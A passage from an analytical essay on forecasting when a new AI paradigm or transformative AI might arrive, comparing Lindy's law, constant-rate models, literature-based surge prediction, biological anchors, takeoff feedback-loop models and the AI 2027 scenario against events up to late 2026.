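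Alexander's account depends on a few rich companies being willing to switch paradigms, and he doesn't expect them to take the risk while language models keep improving. Outside investors have already put $1.03 billion into LeCun's AMI, but Sarma and colleagues put the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year. Byrnes's account requires hardly any investment. He thinks researchers who publish toy models are doing the important work, and that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence.

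An early sign in favour of Byrnes would be a small system, trained from scratch on modest hardware, that learned an unfamiliar job within hours, as a person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot. A theory of the cortex that worked in simulation would also count, since current theories disagree and have produced only toy simulations. Success on a narrow task with little compute would not be enough. In March 2026, for example, researchers published LeWorldModel, a world model with only 15 million parameters. According to 鉅亨網, it succeeded 96% of the time on control tasks such as Push-T, in which a system pushes an object into place, and it planned up to nearly 50 times as fast as existing methods. This result alone doesn't show whether LeWorldModel is the start of LeCun's paradigm or one of many promising results that lead nowhere.

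Alexander's view would gain support if several companies' models stopped improving despite more computation, and the companies then announced a different kind of system that scored slightly above the old record. A stall of several years would count against it, as would a new method that overtook language models while they were still improving. Reasoning models, the one recent change of method that analysts have measured closely, only partly fit his view. They came from a leading company and built on existing models, but they then improved two to three times as fast as other models, rather than at the old rate.

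Forecasters would get little warning in either case. They might need more than a year to confirm that language models had stalled, and the few months of confusion Alexander describes would be over by then. Byrnes estimates that superintelligence would follow a clear sign within two years, and possibly in less than a week.

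## Estimating the time until the next paradigm

If AGI needs a new paradigm, when it arrives depends on how long researchers take to find one. In May 2026, Scott Alexander estimated that time on Astral Codex Ten from the time since the last paradigm shift. A forecaster could instead use the average rate of past shifts, or look in the research literature for signs that a new shift has begun.

### Alexander's estimate from Lindy's law

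Alexander estimates the wait for the next paradigm with Lindy's law, which is to expect something to go on for about as long as it already has. He also used this rule to guess how long the trend in AI would last. The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so his median wait for another advance of that size is nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so his median wait for an advance as large as deep learning is sixteen years.

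If the last paradigm shift was t years ago, the rule gives a probability of t/(t + s) that the next one is more than s years away. This probability is 75% for a wait of more than t/3 years, 50% for more than t years and 25% for more than 3t years.

| Last shift | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, 9 years ago | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
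| Deep learning, 16 years ago | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander draws his main conclusion from the first column. Someone who believes that AGI needs another shift as big as the transformer or deep learning should still see a 25% chance that researchers will make that shift within three to five years. Many people who think language models are enough expect AGI to take about that long.

The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for the next transformer-sized advance. The tail is so long that the average wait is infinite, which is why Alexander reports a median.

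Even if the formula is right, the argument has a gap, because the next advance as big as the transformer may not be the one AGI requires. It might make training far cheaper, for example, and still leave models unable to learn on the job.

### Whether the present is a random moment

The formula comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott assumed that the date of the visit was not special, so there was a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of the Wall's life. In that case, the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later, and Gott published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

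Suppose that the time t since the last shift is a fraction f of the interval between that shift and the next. The remaining wait is longer than s if and only if f is less than t/(t + s). If f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability of this is t/(t + s).

Gott tested the rule on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day the 1993 paper came out. The rule gave each leader a 95% chance of staying in office for a further period between 1/39 and 39 times as long as they had already served. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, counted 295 successes and 17 failures, with one case undecided.

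This is less impressive than it looks, because Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that guesses of this kind are right about as often as they should be, whatever the true pattern of lifespans. For example, if we guess every year that a person will live as long again as they already have, half of the guesses over their life are too low and half are too high. But the guess for a child is usually far too low, and the guess for a 70-year-old far too high. The rule's 95% range for the next transformer-sized shift is also so wide, from about three months to 351 years, that the shift is unlikely to fall outside it.

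The physicist Carlton Caves makes the most serious objection to Gott's formula. Suppose every paradigm lasted exactly 20 years. A forecaster who knew this, but not when the current paradigm began, could reasonably think that they were equally likely to be at any point in its life. After learning that it was nine years old, they should expect it to last eleven more years, and it would no longer matter that they had observed it at a random moment. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that the forecast always depends on what the forecaster already believed about durations. Gott's formula follows only from a starting belief that favours no time scale over any other.

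In 1999 Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of six dogs, all over ten years old, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Caves gave two-to-one odds, which on Gott's rule made the bets very attractive. Gott declined, replying that the rule applies to a dog picked at random and not to the oldest ones in a group. All six dogs had died by 2008.

Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* defends a limited version of the rule. In its example, a visitor who knows nothing about geysers finds two that have been spouting, one for a few minutes and the other for years. It seems reasonable to expect the second to go on for longer. If the visitor should reason the same way about minutes as about years, Gott's formula follows. Caves accepts this too, so the two sides mostly disagree about how often people are that ignorant.

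AI forecasters have a few past intervals between paradigms to look at, and Gott agrees that records of similar cases can give a better estimate than his rule does. Forecasters also may not be asking at a random moment, as the rule requires. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. The rule will overestimate the wait for the next paradigm if people ask mostly when the present one seems to be stalling, and underestimate it if they ask because the present one has just become famous.

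The rule would also have done badly during the one long interval on Alexander's list, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010. In 2009 it would have given about a 2% chance of a shift within a year and a median date of 2051. Under the rule, an imminent shift becomes less likely as the wait grows. That makes sense if a long wait shows that shifts are hard to find, but not if researchers are steadily getting closer to one.

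### A constant rate of shifts

Caves compares Gott's rule with a simpler method, using the example of the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. In 1996, the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving all 30 clubs an equal chance each year raised that to 26%. The White Sox won in 2005. One win can't settle which method is better, but the simpler method takes the number of clubs into account and Gott's rule does not.

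For paradigms, the corresponding fact would be the average rate of past shifts. A constant-rate model assumes that shifts arrive at random, at an average of λ per year, and that a recent one makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one shift within s years is then

1 − e^(−λs)

Alexander's list has four shifts in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, starting with deep learning and transformers, so λ is 1/4 per year. Someone who thinks only the first two were big enough to count would use 1/8.

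| Estimate | Chance of a shift within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law, from deep learning | 16% | 16 years |
| Lindy's law, from transformers | 25% | 9 years |
| Constant rate, two shifts in 16 years | 31% | 5.5 years |
| Constant rate, four shifts in 16 years | 53% | 2.8 years |

The estimate depends more on how many past shifts are counted than on the mathematics, and historians of AI disagree about the count. It also depends on the starting date. A period that begins in 2010 begins with a shift, deep learning, which makes the rate look too high. Excluding that shift reduces the counts to three and one, and the chances to 43% and 17%. Starting just after 1967 gives four shifts in 59 years and a chance of 18%.

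A forecaster who expects AGI to need a particular kind of shift should lower the rate further. If only half of all shifts are of that kind, the estimate based on four shifts falls from 53% to 31%, the same as the estimate based on two.

Lindy's law estimates the wait for the next shift using only the time since the last one, which the constant-rate model ignores. Ord connects the two by supposing that shifts arrive at a constant rate, but that the forecaster doesn't know the rate and starts by treating all rates up to some high limit as equally likely. Each year without a shift is evidence against the higher rates, so the forecaster should expect a longer wait even though the actual rate hasn't changed. As t, the number of years since the last shift, grows, the chance of waiting at least another s years approaches t/(t + s), which is Lindy's law.

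The same reasoning can include past shifts. If n shifts occurred in the last T years, the chance of none in the next s years is

(T / (T + s))^(n + 1)

Lindy's law is the case where n, the number of past shifts counted, is zero. If we count only the transformer in the 16 years since the shift to deep learning, the chance of another shift within three years is 29%, close to Alexander's 25%. If we count three shifts, the chance is 50%. This method seems better than using a single constant rate because it accounts for the uncertainty in estimating a rate from only one or three shifts, but the result still depends on how many shifts we count.

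### More researchers and harder ideas

All these estimates treat a year of research in 2026 as equal to a year in 2010. Alexander thinks the next shift will come sooner than Lindy's law implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the number of AI publications more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, to almost 500,000, which is some evidence of growth. But the paper also argues that machine learning has become inefficient, with people in the same narrow subfield working on the same problems and reaching similar conclusions. The amount of exploration may therefore have grown much less than the number of papers.

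Ideas may also be getting harder to find, which would lengthen the wait for the next paradigm. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued this in 2020 after comparing the number of researchers in various fields with the progress they made. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their results suggest that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several objections from critics, including that the measurements are flawed and that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce.

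We can estimate how far these two effects cancel out by applying Lindy's law to research effort instead of years. The median wait is then the time researchers need to repeat all the effort made since the last shift. If effort doubles every d years, the median wait s satisfies

2^(s/d) = 2 − 2^(−t/d)

Suppose effort has doubled every 11 years, roughly in line with publications. For transformers, with t = 9, the median wait falls from nine years to 5.7. If each unit of effort also loses half its productivity every 13 years, useful effort barely grows, and the median rises to 8.3 years.

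This supports Alexander's remark that growth in a field usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. But it depends on an economy-wide average that may not fit AI, and on publications, which are a poor measure of effort. If useful effort has been doubling every three years, the median wait is only 2.7 years.

### AI's help with research

AI that does research should make the next paradigm shift come sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that AI research probably gets harder over time, as research does in other fields, but that automation could far outweigh this because developers could add researchers by adding computers. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast is the best evidence so far of a large effect. If the rate of paradigm shifts also doubled, the estimate based on two shifts in 16 years would rise from 31% to 53%.

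It might not double, because finding a new paradigm is different from improving models within the present one. The first obstacle is testing. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites an AI system that generated about 5,000 distinct research ideas, of which 21 led to innovations. AI can produce ideas cheaply, but someone has to pay for the experiments that show which ones work. Models have improved a great deal since then and may choose better ideas to test, but a radically new method might look unpromising in any small test.

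AI could also direct researchers towards familiar subjects. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as others and receive 4.84 times as many citations, but that the range of topics studied shrinks by 4.63% as their work moves towards areas with the most data. Some of the difference in output may be because productive scientists adopt AI sooner. The narrowing is small, but it would tend to delay a new paradigm, since the last few came from approaches that most of the field was neglecting or had not tried.

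AI's help probably shortens the wait for the next paradigm by more than rising difficulty lengthens it. The size of the effect is a guess, because nobody has measured how AI changes the rate of large discoveries.

### From invention to full use

A new paradigm also takes time to develop. If the next one needs five years, as the transformer did before ChatGPT, any paradigm in full use by 2030 must have existed by 2025, perhaps in a paper that few people have read. By Lindy's law, there is a 53% chance that researchers will invent another advance as large as the transformer within ten years, and a 36% chance that they will do so within the first five, leaving five years for development.

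Alexander expects a much shorter delay because the computing power is now in place, and past delays partly support him. Hidden Markov models took about twenty years to succeed in speech recognition, and neural networks like LeNet took 23 years in image recognition, both much longer than the transformer took. But three cases are too few to establish a trend, and they include only methods that eventually succeeded.

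Data centres and general software for managing large computing jobs would help with almost any new method, but chips and programming libraries designed for today's neural networks would help much less if the method worked very differently. A delay of one or two years therefore seems plausible for a method within deep learning, and five or more for a method outside it.

### Signs in the research literature

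Forecasters can't use rates to work out which year to worry about or where to look, but they can instead search the research literature for topics that are about to grow quickly. *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018) describes one way to do this for medical research, by comparing how researchers use a topic's vocabulary in one year with how they used it before.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) made the largest attempt, covering all of science, in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*. Following Kuhn's suggestion that citations could reveal research communities, they used citations to sort tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 communities, each working on a shared problem. They then tried to predict which communities' share of the world's papers would grow by more than 8% a year over the next three years.

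Four indicators turned out to be useful:

- how recently the community's share of papers had peaked
- how new its papers were on average
- whether it had begun to cite more recent work than usual
- how many of its papers were in the top 250 journals

Klavans and colleagues combined these into a score and compared the results with a standard from an earlier American intelligence programme. Under that standard, predictions were useful to an analyst if at least 33% of them came true and they included at least 50% of all surges. The method met this standard in six of nine broad fields. In computing, 172 of 3,261 communities surged after 2014. Klavans and colleagues predicted 258 surges, of which 111 happened, so 43% of their predictions were right and they included 65% of the surges. Random picks would have been right about 5% of the time.

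These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy. Klavans and colleagues chose the score's weights using data from 2013 and 2014, and they set the number of predictions at one and a half times the number of surges that occurred, which a real forecaster could not know. But the score has only four weights and there are so many communities that the method clearly has some predictive power.

It would probably not have given early warning of a paradigm shift in AI. Its ten highest-scoring computing topics for 2014 included software-defined networks, mobile security and the internet of things. Eight of the ten surged, but deep learning was not among them, even though AlexNet had come out two years earlier. The top ten for 2018 included convolutional neural networks and word embedding, a way of representing words as numbers, but not transformers, which were a year old. Deep learning and transformers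 may have been further down the lists, and some early transformer papers might have been counted under word embedding.

The study's design makes such misses likely. Klavans and colleagues sorted papers published after 2012 into communities that already existed, so an entirely new community could not appear in the 2014 forecast. Their main tests also excluded communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, though a new paradigm may begin with two or three.

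Their best indicators also favour topics that are already growing. Of the larger communities whose share of papers was at its peak in 2013, 18% went on to surge, compared with only 4 of the 13,150 whose share had peaked more than five years earlier. A forecaster using this method would nearly always bet against revivals of old ideas, and deep learning was such a revival.

Even a method that detected every surge in papers might identify a new paradigm too late, since the surge in deep learning papers came a year after AlexNet's public win.

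## How forecasting models and scenarios represent breaks

To turn an estimate of when researchers will find the next paradigm into a forecast of transformative AI, a forecaster also has to decide how the discovery would change the pace of progress and where to include it in the calculation. Suppose AI is 45 ECI points short of some milestone and gains 15 points a year. At that rate, it reaches the milestone in three years. A forecaster can add a break to this calculation in five places.

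- A parameter: a forecaster who expects better methods sets the rate at 20 points a year, and the wait falls to two years and three months.
- A random event: in each simulated future, a discovery that doubles the rate may come at any time, with an average wait of eight years.
- A feedback loop: better AI does more of the research, so the rate climbs steadily from 15 to 30 points a year as AI crosses the gap. The wait is then about two years and two months.
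- An adjustment by judgement: the forecaster runs the model, gets three years, and says four because the model must have left something out.
- A turn in a story: the writer of a scenario has researchers make a discovery in a particular month and works out what follows.

If the random discovery takes eight years on average, there is a 31% chance that it comes within three years. In the other 69% of futures, AI reaches the milestone after three years as before, so the median doesn't move. But the chance of arrival within two years rises from zero to about 12%. If AI cannot reach the milestone without the discovery, the same average wait puts the median at 5.5 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how often paradigms change and still disagree by years about when AI will reach the milestone, if only one of them thinks it requires a new paradigm.

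### Biological anchors and its smooth rates

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, treated transformative AI as arriving when a developer can afford the computation needed to train it. The amount of computation a developer can afford rises as spending grows and chips get cheaper, while the amount needed falls as algorithms improve.

Nobody knew the second quantity, so Cotra spread the probability over several biological comparisons. One used the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. Others used the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size on tasks that take a short, medium or long time to show results. The largest used the computation performed by all animal brains since nervous systems evolved. According to Epoch AI, these comparisons had 90% of the weight, and the remaining 10% went to the possibility that they were all too low.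 Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting probabilities as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Cotra distinguished incremental algorithmic progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. She modeled incremental progress as a steady fall in the computation needed to train transformative AI, which halved every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it reached a floor. These halving rates do not include breakthroughs. A future in which AI needs a breakthrough first fits best into the last 10% of probability, which Cotra assigned to none of the anchors. That 10% makes the forecast later but cannot make it change suddenly.

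The forecast now looks about twenty years too late, and the reason has little to do with breakthroughs. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the model's growth rates with what happened. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, should have grown 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. The effect on the date follows from

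years to cross the gap = log(requirement / computation in 2020) / log(yearly growth)

If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, the wait is about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one. (Cotra's median was later than 22 years partly because of the floor on the requirement.) Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved threefold a year. Correcting only that number shortens the wait to 13 years.

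Cotra reached the 30% in two steps, and both made it too low. The main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale and so looks small in small experiments.

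Cotra admitted spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that a complicated forecast could depend heavily on a number that had received so little attention. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important rates instead of distributions. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to 2040.

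Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected instead that some paradigm shift would make Cotra's whole calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this has not happened, and the only kink in the trends since the report came out is the 2024 one in METR's time horizon, which Cotra was not measuring.

But Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, people would have decades to find something better. This is a good argument however the technology develops. If deep learning had a 40% chance of succeeding by 2035, and another method independently had the same chance, the probability that at least one would succeed by then would be 64%. A model that follows a single paradigm will therefore tend to give dates that are too late, even if all its parameters are right.

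### Acceleration from AI doing research

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model used Cotra's method of estimating how much computation AGI needs and added a feedback loop. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In the model, research effort rises as AI automates tasks, so algorithms improve and effective compute grows faster, which lets AI automate more tasks. The model also assumes that each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last, which weakens the loop.

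The loop adds little speed at first. Suppose all tasks take people equal time, AI does its share instantly, and people move to the remaining tasks. Their output is then multiplied by 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share. The multiplier is 1.25 when AI does a fifth of the tasks, 2 when it does half, and 10 when it does nine-tenths. Waiting for experiments makes the real gains smaller, but most of the acceleration still comes near the end.

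According to Astral Codex Ten, adding the loop moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. The wrong growth rates had a larger effect, since the same model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's figures for computation and algorithms.

Whether such a loop runs away depends on how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this ratio b. If the first doubling takes T months,

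time for n doublings = T(1 + b + b² + … + b^(n−1))

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months when b is 0.7, five years when b is 1, and thirteen years when b is 1.2. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, used about 0.7 in its original model of what follows full automation. Its newer model has a median of 1.2 when computation is fixed and only the AI's choice of research improves. But 38% of its simulations have b below 1, and 17% are at least as fast as the original. There is little data for estimating b, so the forecast includes both an explosion within two years and slow progress.

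A loop of this kind can sharply change a trend without any particular discovery. It measures research output by efficiency gained, so a new paradigm counts the same as a thousand small improvements that together save as much computation. A discovery that let models learn on the job would not count unless it also reduced the computation needed for training.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is the first substantial evidence about how strong the loop is. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), recent gains in ECI produced much more research labour than Davidson had expected. That labour sped up progress, which is evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computation for experiments to prevent this so early. The shortage could still matter later, especially if important algorithms show their value only in ever larger training runs.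 Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model combines a capability trend with a feedback loop. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, progress depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose taste matches that of the best human researcher is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and can fully automate AI research. Each forecaster supplies a probability distribution for every parameter, and the program samples from these to simulate many possible futures.

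The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder would take. At first, this estimate was based only on METR's time horizon. The forecasters guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would have and extended the trend, adjusting for slower compute growth, AI's help with research, and doublings that get easier as horizons lengthen. But nobody knows the right horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the organisation, cut his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.

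In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two more anchors. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the excess over 1 doubles every d months,

months to the milestone = d × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for the present uplift, 20 for the uplift at the milestone, and five months for the uplift's excess over 1 to double. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months, ending in spring 2028. The other new anchor is revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, so a guess at its revenue when it first has an Automated Coder can be converted into a level of capability.

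The present uplift is hard to establish. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that falls between these estimates.

All three anchors gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. The reason is weak because the same people picked the parameters for each anchor, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The anchors also share a forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so a plateau or a sudden improvement in methods would make all three wrong.

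### Where a new paradigm would go

The AI Futures Model has no variable for a new paradigm. In the August version, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, and research raises effective compute at a rate that depends on labour, computation and research taste. The model can produce a break if the feedback loop between AI progress and AI research is strong, but not through a chance discovery that occurs in only some simulated futures.

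Kokotajlo considered giving new paradigms a yearly percentage chance of changing the slope of the time-horizon trend. AI Futures Project's 2025 account lists this among the unsettled questions about the trend. The change would have treated a new paradigm as a random event, as in the earlier example, and would have needed the kind of rate that historians of AI disagree about.

Kokotajlo did not make it a priority because only two alleged limits of present methods seemed serious, the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that models need, and neither seemed certain to prevent AI from automating AI research. A company could perhaps make up for them by training on data from all its deployed agents and updating the model often. Once AI had sped up research, paradigm shifts would soon follow. On this view, a model of when automation happens can leave out new paradigms because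 they result from automation. But if an Automated Coder itself needs continual learning, the model's dates are too early, and it has no mechanism to correct them.

Forecasters have to cover that case with their own adjustments. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from the model's result of late 2030 to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model and thought it had been right. Kokotajlo kept the median but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. In August Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

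Lifland and Halstead both allowed for surprises by moving the date later. This is natural for someone thinking about bugs and bottlenecks, which usually cause delay, but surprises can also bring the date forward. Widening the range, roughly as Kokotajlo did, would have been more honest than moving the median later.

The model's largest revision also came from judgement about its structure. The version behind AI 2027 forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, as early as January 2027. The December 2025 version moved the forecast to December 2031. About two of the five years of delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The authors had overlooked diminishing returns and found a bug in the old calculation. Another year came from counting computation for experiments as an input to research, and the rest came from lower estimates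 of various growth rates. They say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The next large revision went the other way, and this time evidence caused it. METR had roughly estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the change. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (This fits splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

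All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Several methods contributed to the change in their forecasts.

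| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
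| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method adjusts a simulation's forecast after an unexpected break. Lifland and colleagues kept the model, discarded every simulated future that failed to match the new observation, and took the median of the rest. But the remaining futures were rare ones with unusual parameter values, and the researchers had little reason to check that those values made sense together. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the median date moved later. They could not reach firm conclusions about why the model had been wrong, so its February date deserves less weight than the dates from the simpler extrapolations.

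The simpler methods are also not independent of one another, because several use figures from the same company. Applying the same 80% share to METR's full range for the acceleration would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, and 1.2 would be unremarkable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who works for METR, which wrote the assessment, called for much more and better evidence.

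Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He also complains that forecasters should have updated months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing a faster pace. Naam disagrees more fundamentally, because AI's record on work inside OpenAI also falls far short of the curve in *AI 2027*. Both could be right about their own data. AI may be speeding up research that a computer can check while remaining unreliable at messier work, and the date of full automation depends on the messier work.

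In November, the forecasters became more pessimistic about the time left because of a faster rate, which they attributed to the feedback loop. The change did not involve a new paradigm, and nobody had announced one.

### The breakthroughs in AI 2027

A scenario can include a discovery more easily than a model can, because its writer can choose the month when it happens. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the AI 2027 team had found no good scenario that followed events all the way through. The team published its own in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Our first project* outlines the scenario, in which AI agents spread by 2026, coding is fully automated in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion occurs late that year.

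The story follows OpenBrain, an invented company, and dates its main research advances to 2027:

- In January, its model Agent-2 begins to train continually, with new parameters every day.
- In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to make two breakthroughs. One lets a model pass rich internal signals from one step of its thinking to the next, where earlier models had to write their thoughts down as text. The other is a more efficient way to train a model on the results of its own long, expensive efforts.
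- By September, automated researchers have found much more efficient ways to learn, and these produce Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person.

The first of these would partly provide the continual learning that critics say is missing. The later ones come from AI's help with research, so even in the scenario, most of the new methods arrive after research has begun to accelerate, and then accelerate it further.

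In August 2026, AI Futures Project compared the scenario with actual events and estimated that events were unfolding at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the sixteen months since publication corresponded to twelve months in the scenario. Kokotajlo used this comparison to forecast later events by slowing the rest of the scenario by the same proportion. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

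None of the scripted breakthroughs was due before January 2027, so they cannot have contributed to that grade. The forecasters graded quantities such as AI's effect on research speed, and the scenario had projected nearly all of these along fairly smooth curves. Its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. So did its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since the measured gap was about seven months.

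The scenario's predictions of sudden turns were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power an urgent priority by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign of this. OpenBrain also had security good enough to stop major criminal hackers, but the forecasters judged that the real companies did not. Among the quantitative predictions, the largest error was about public attention to AI.

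These are only a few cases, and the forecasters graded their own predictions. They left the oldest predictions out of the August evaluation, and they did not grade one about Chinese computing power because they had too little data. Still, one would expect this pattern, because a predicted trend can be off by 25% and still be nearly right, while a predicted event either happens or doesn't. A scenario with ten events, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only about an 11% chance of getting them all right.

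The measures behind the summary figure also differ widely. Three months after the August grading, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Slowing the whole scenario by one percentage assumes that all its parts are delayed in the same proportion, but AI's acceleration of research, the part that matters most for the breakthroughs, may be ahead of schedule.

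The dates in AI 2027 were never meant to be exact. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. The scenario's treatment of breakthroughs is useful mainly as a list of things to look for. If a company announces a model that no longer reasons in readable text, a reader of AI 2027 will know why that might matter, even if the date differs from the scenario's.

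### Scenarios without dates

Government planners often need a plan that works tolerably in several futures, not a prediction of the most likely one. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise using forecasts to structure a set of scenarios and choosing observable signs that would trigger a change of plan. Planners can then use the forecast to decide which futures are worth preparing for, without having to rely on its median.

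The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took this approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026). Its four scenarios have progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating by 2030. The report treats all four as plausible, so a ministry using them would have to consider progress stalling as well as accelerating. AI 2027 has two endings, but both follow the same acceleration.

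Scenarios defined by the pace of progress do not specify its cause. Progress could stall because present methods had reached their limit or because investors had stopped paying for computation. A new paradigm might end a stall caused by limited methods within months, as Alexander expects, but would do less about one caused by lost funding. A planner who cares about paradigms would want to split the stalling scenario in two, with a different trigger for each. Heavy spending with flat scores at several companies would point to limited methods, while falling investment would point to lost funding.

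The delays that make trend breaks hard to see also affect triggers. Suppose the best ECI score has been rising by 15 points a year, and a government agrees to act if the score is five points below the trend after six months. If progress stops, the score will be 7.5 points below the trend and the trigger will go off. If progress falls back to its old rate of about 8 points a year, the shortfall will be about 3.5 points and the trigger won't go off. A tighter threshold would catch the slowdown, but ordinary differences between models would also set it off.

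A new paradigm would need its own trigger, because the first signs might not appear on any trend. One candidate would be a small system that learned an unfamiliar job within hours. To detect acceleration, a government could require companies to report how much AI is speeding up their research, instead of waiting to see it in released models. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR might have to give up measuring time horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much to build and test. A trigger tied to that chart would then stop working just when progress was fastest. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would have little reason to recruit human researchers, so hiring would be a cruder but longer-lasting signal.

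## From new capability to widespread use

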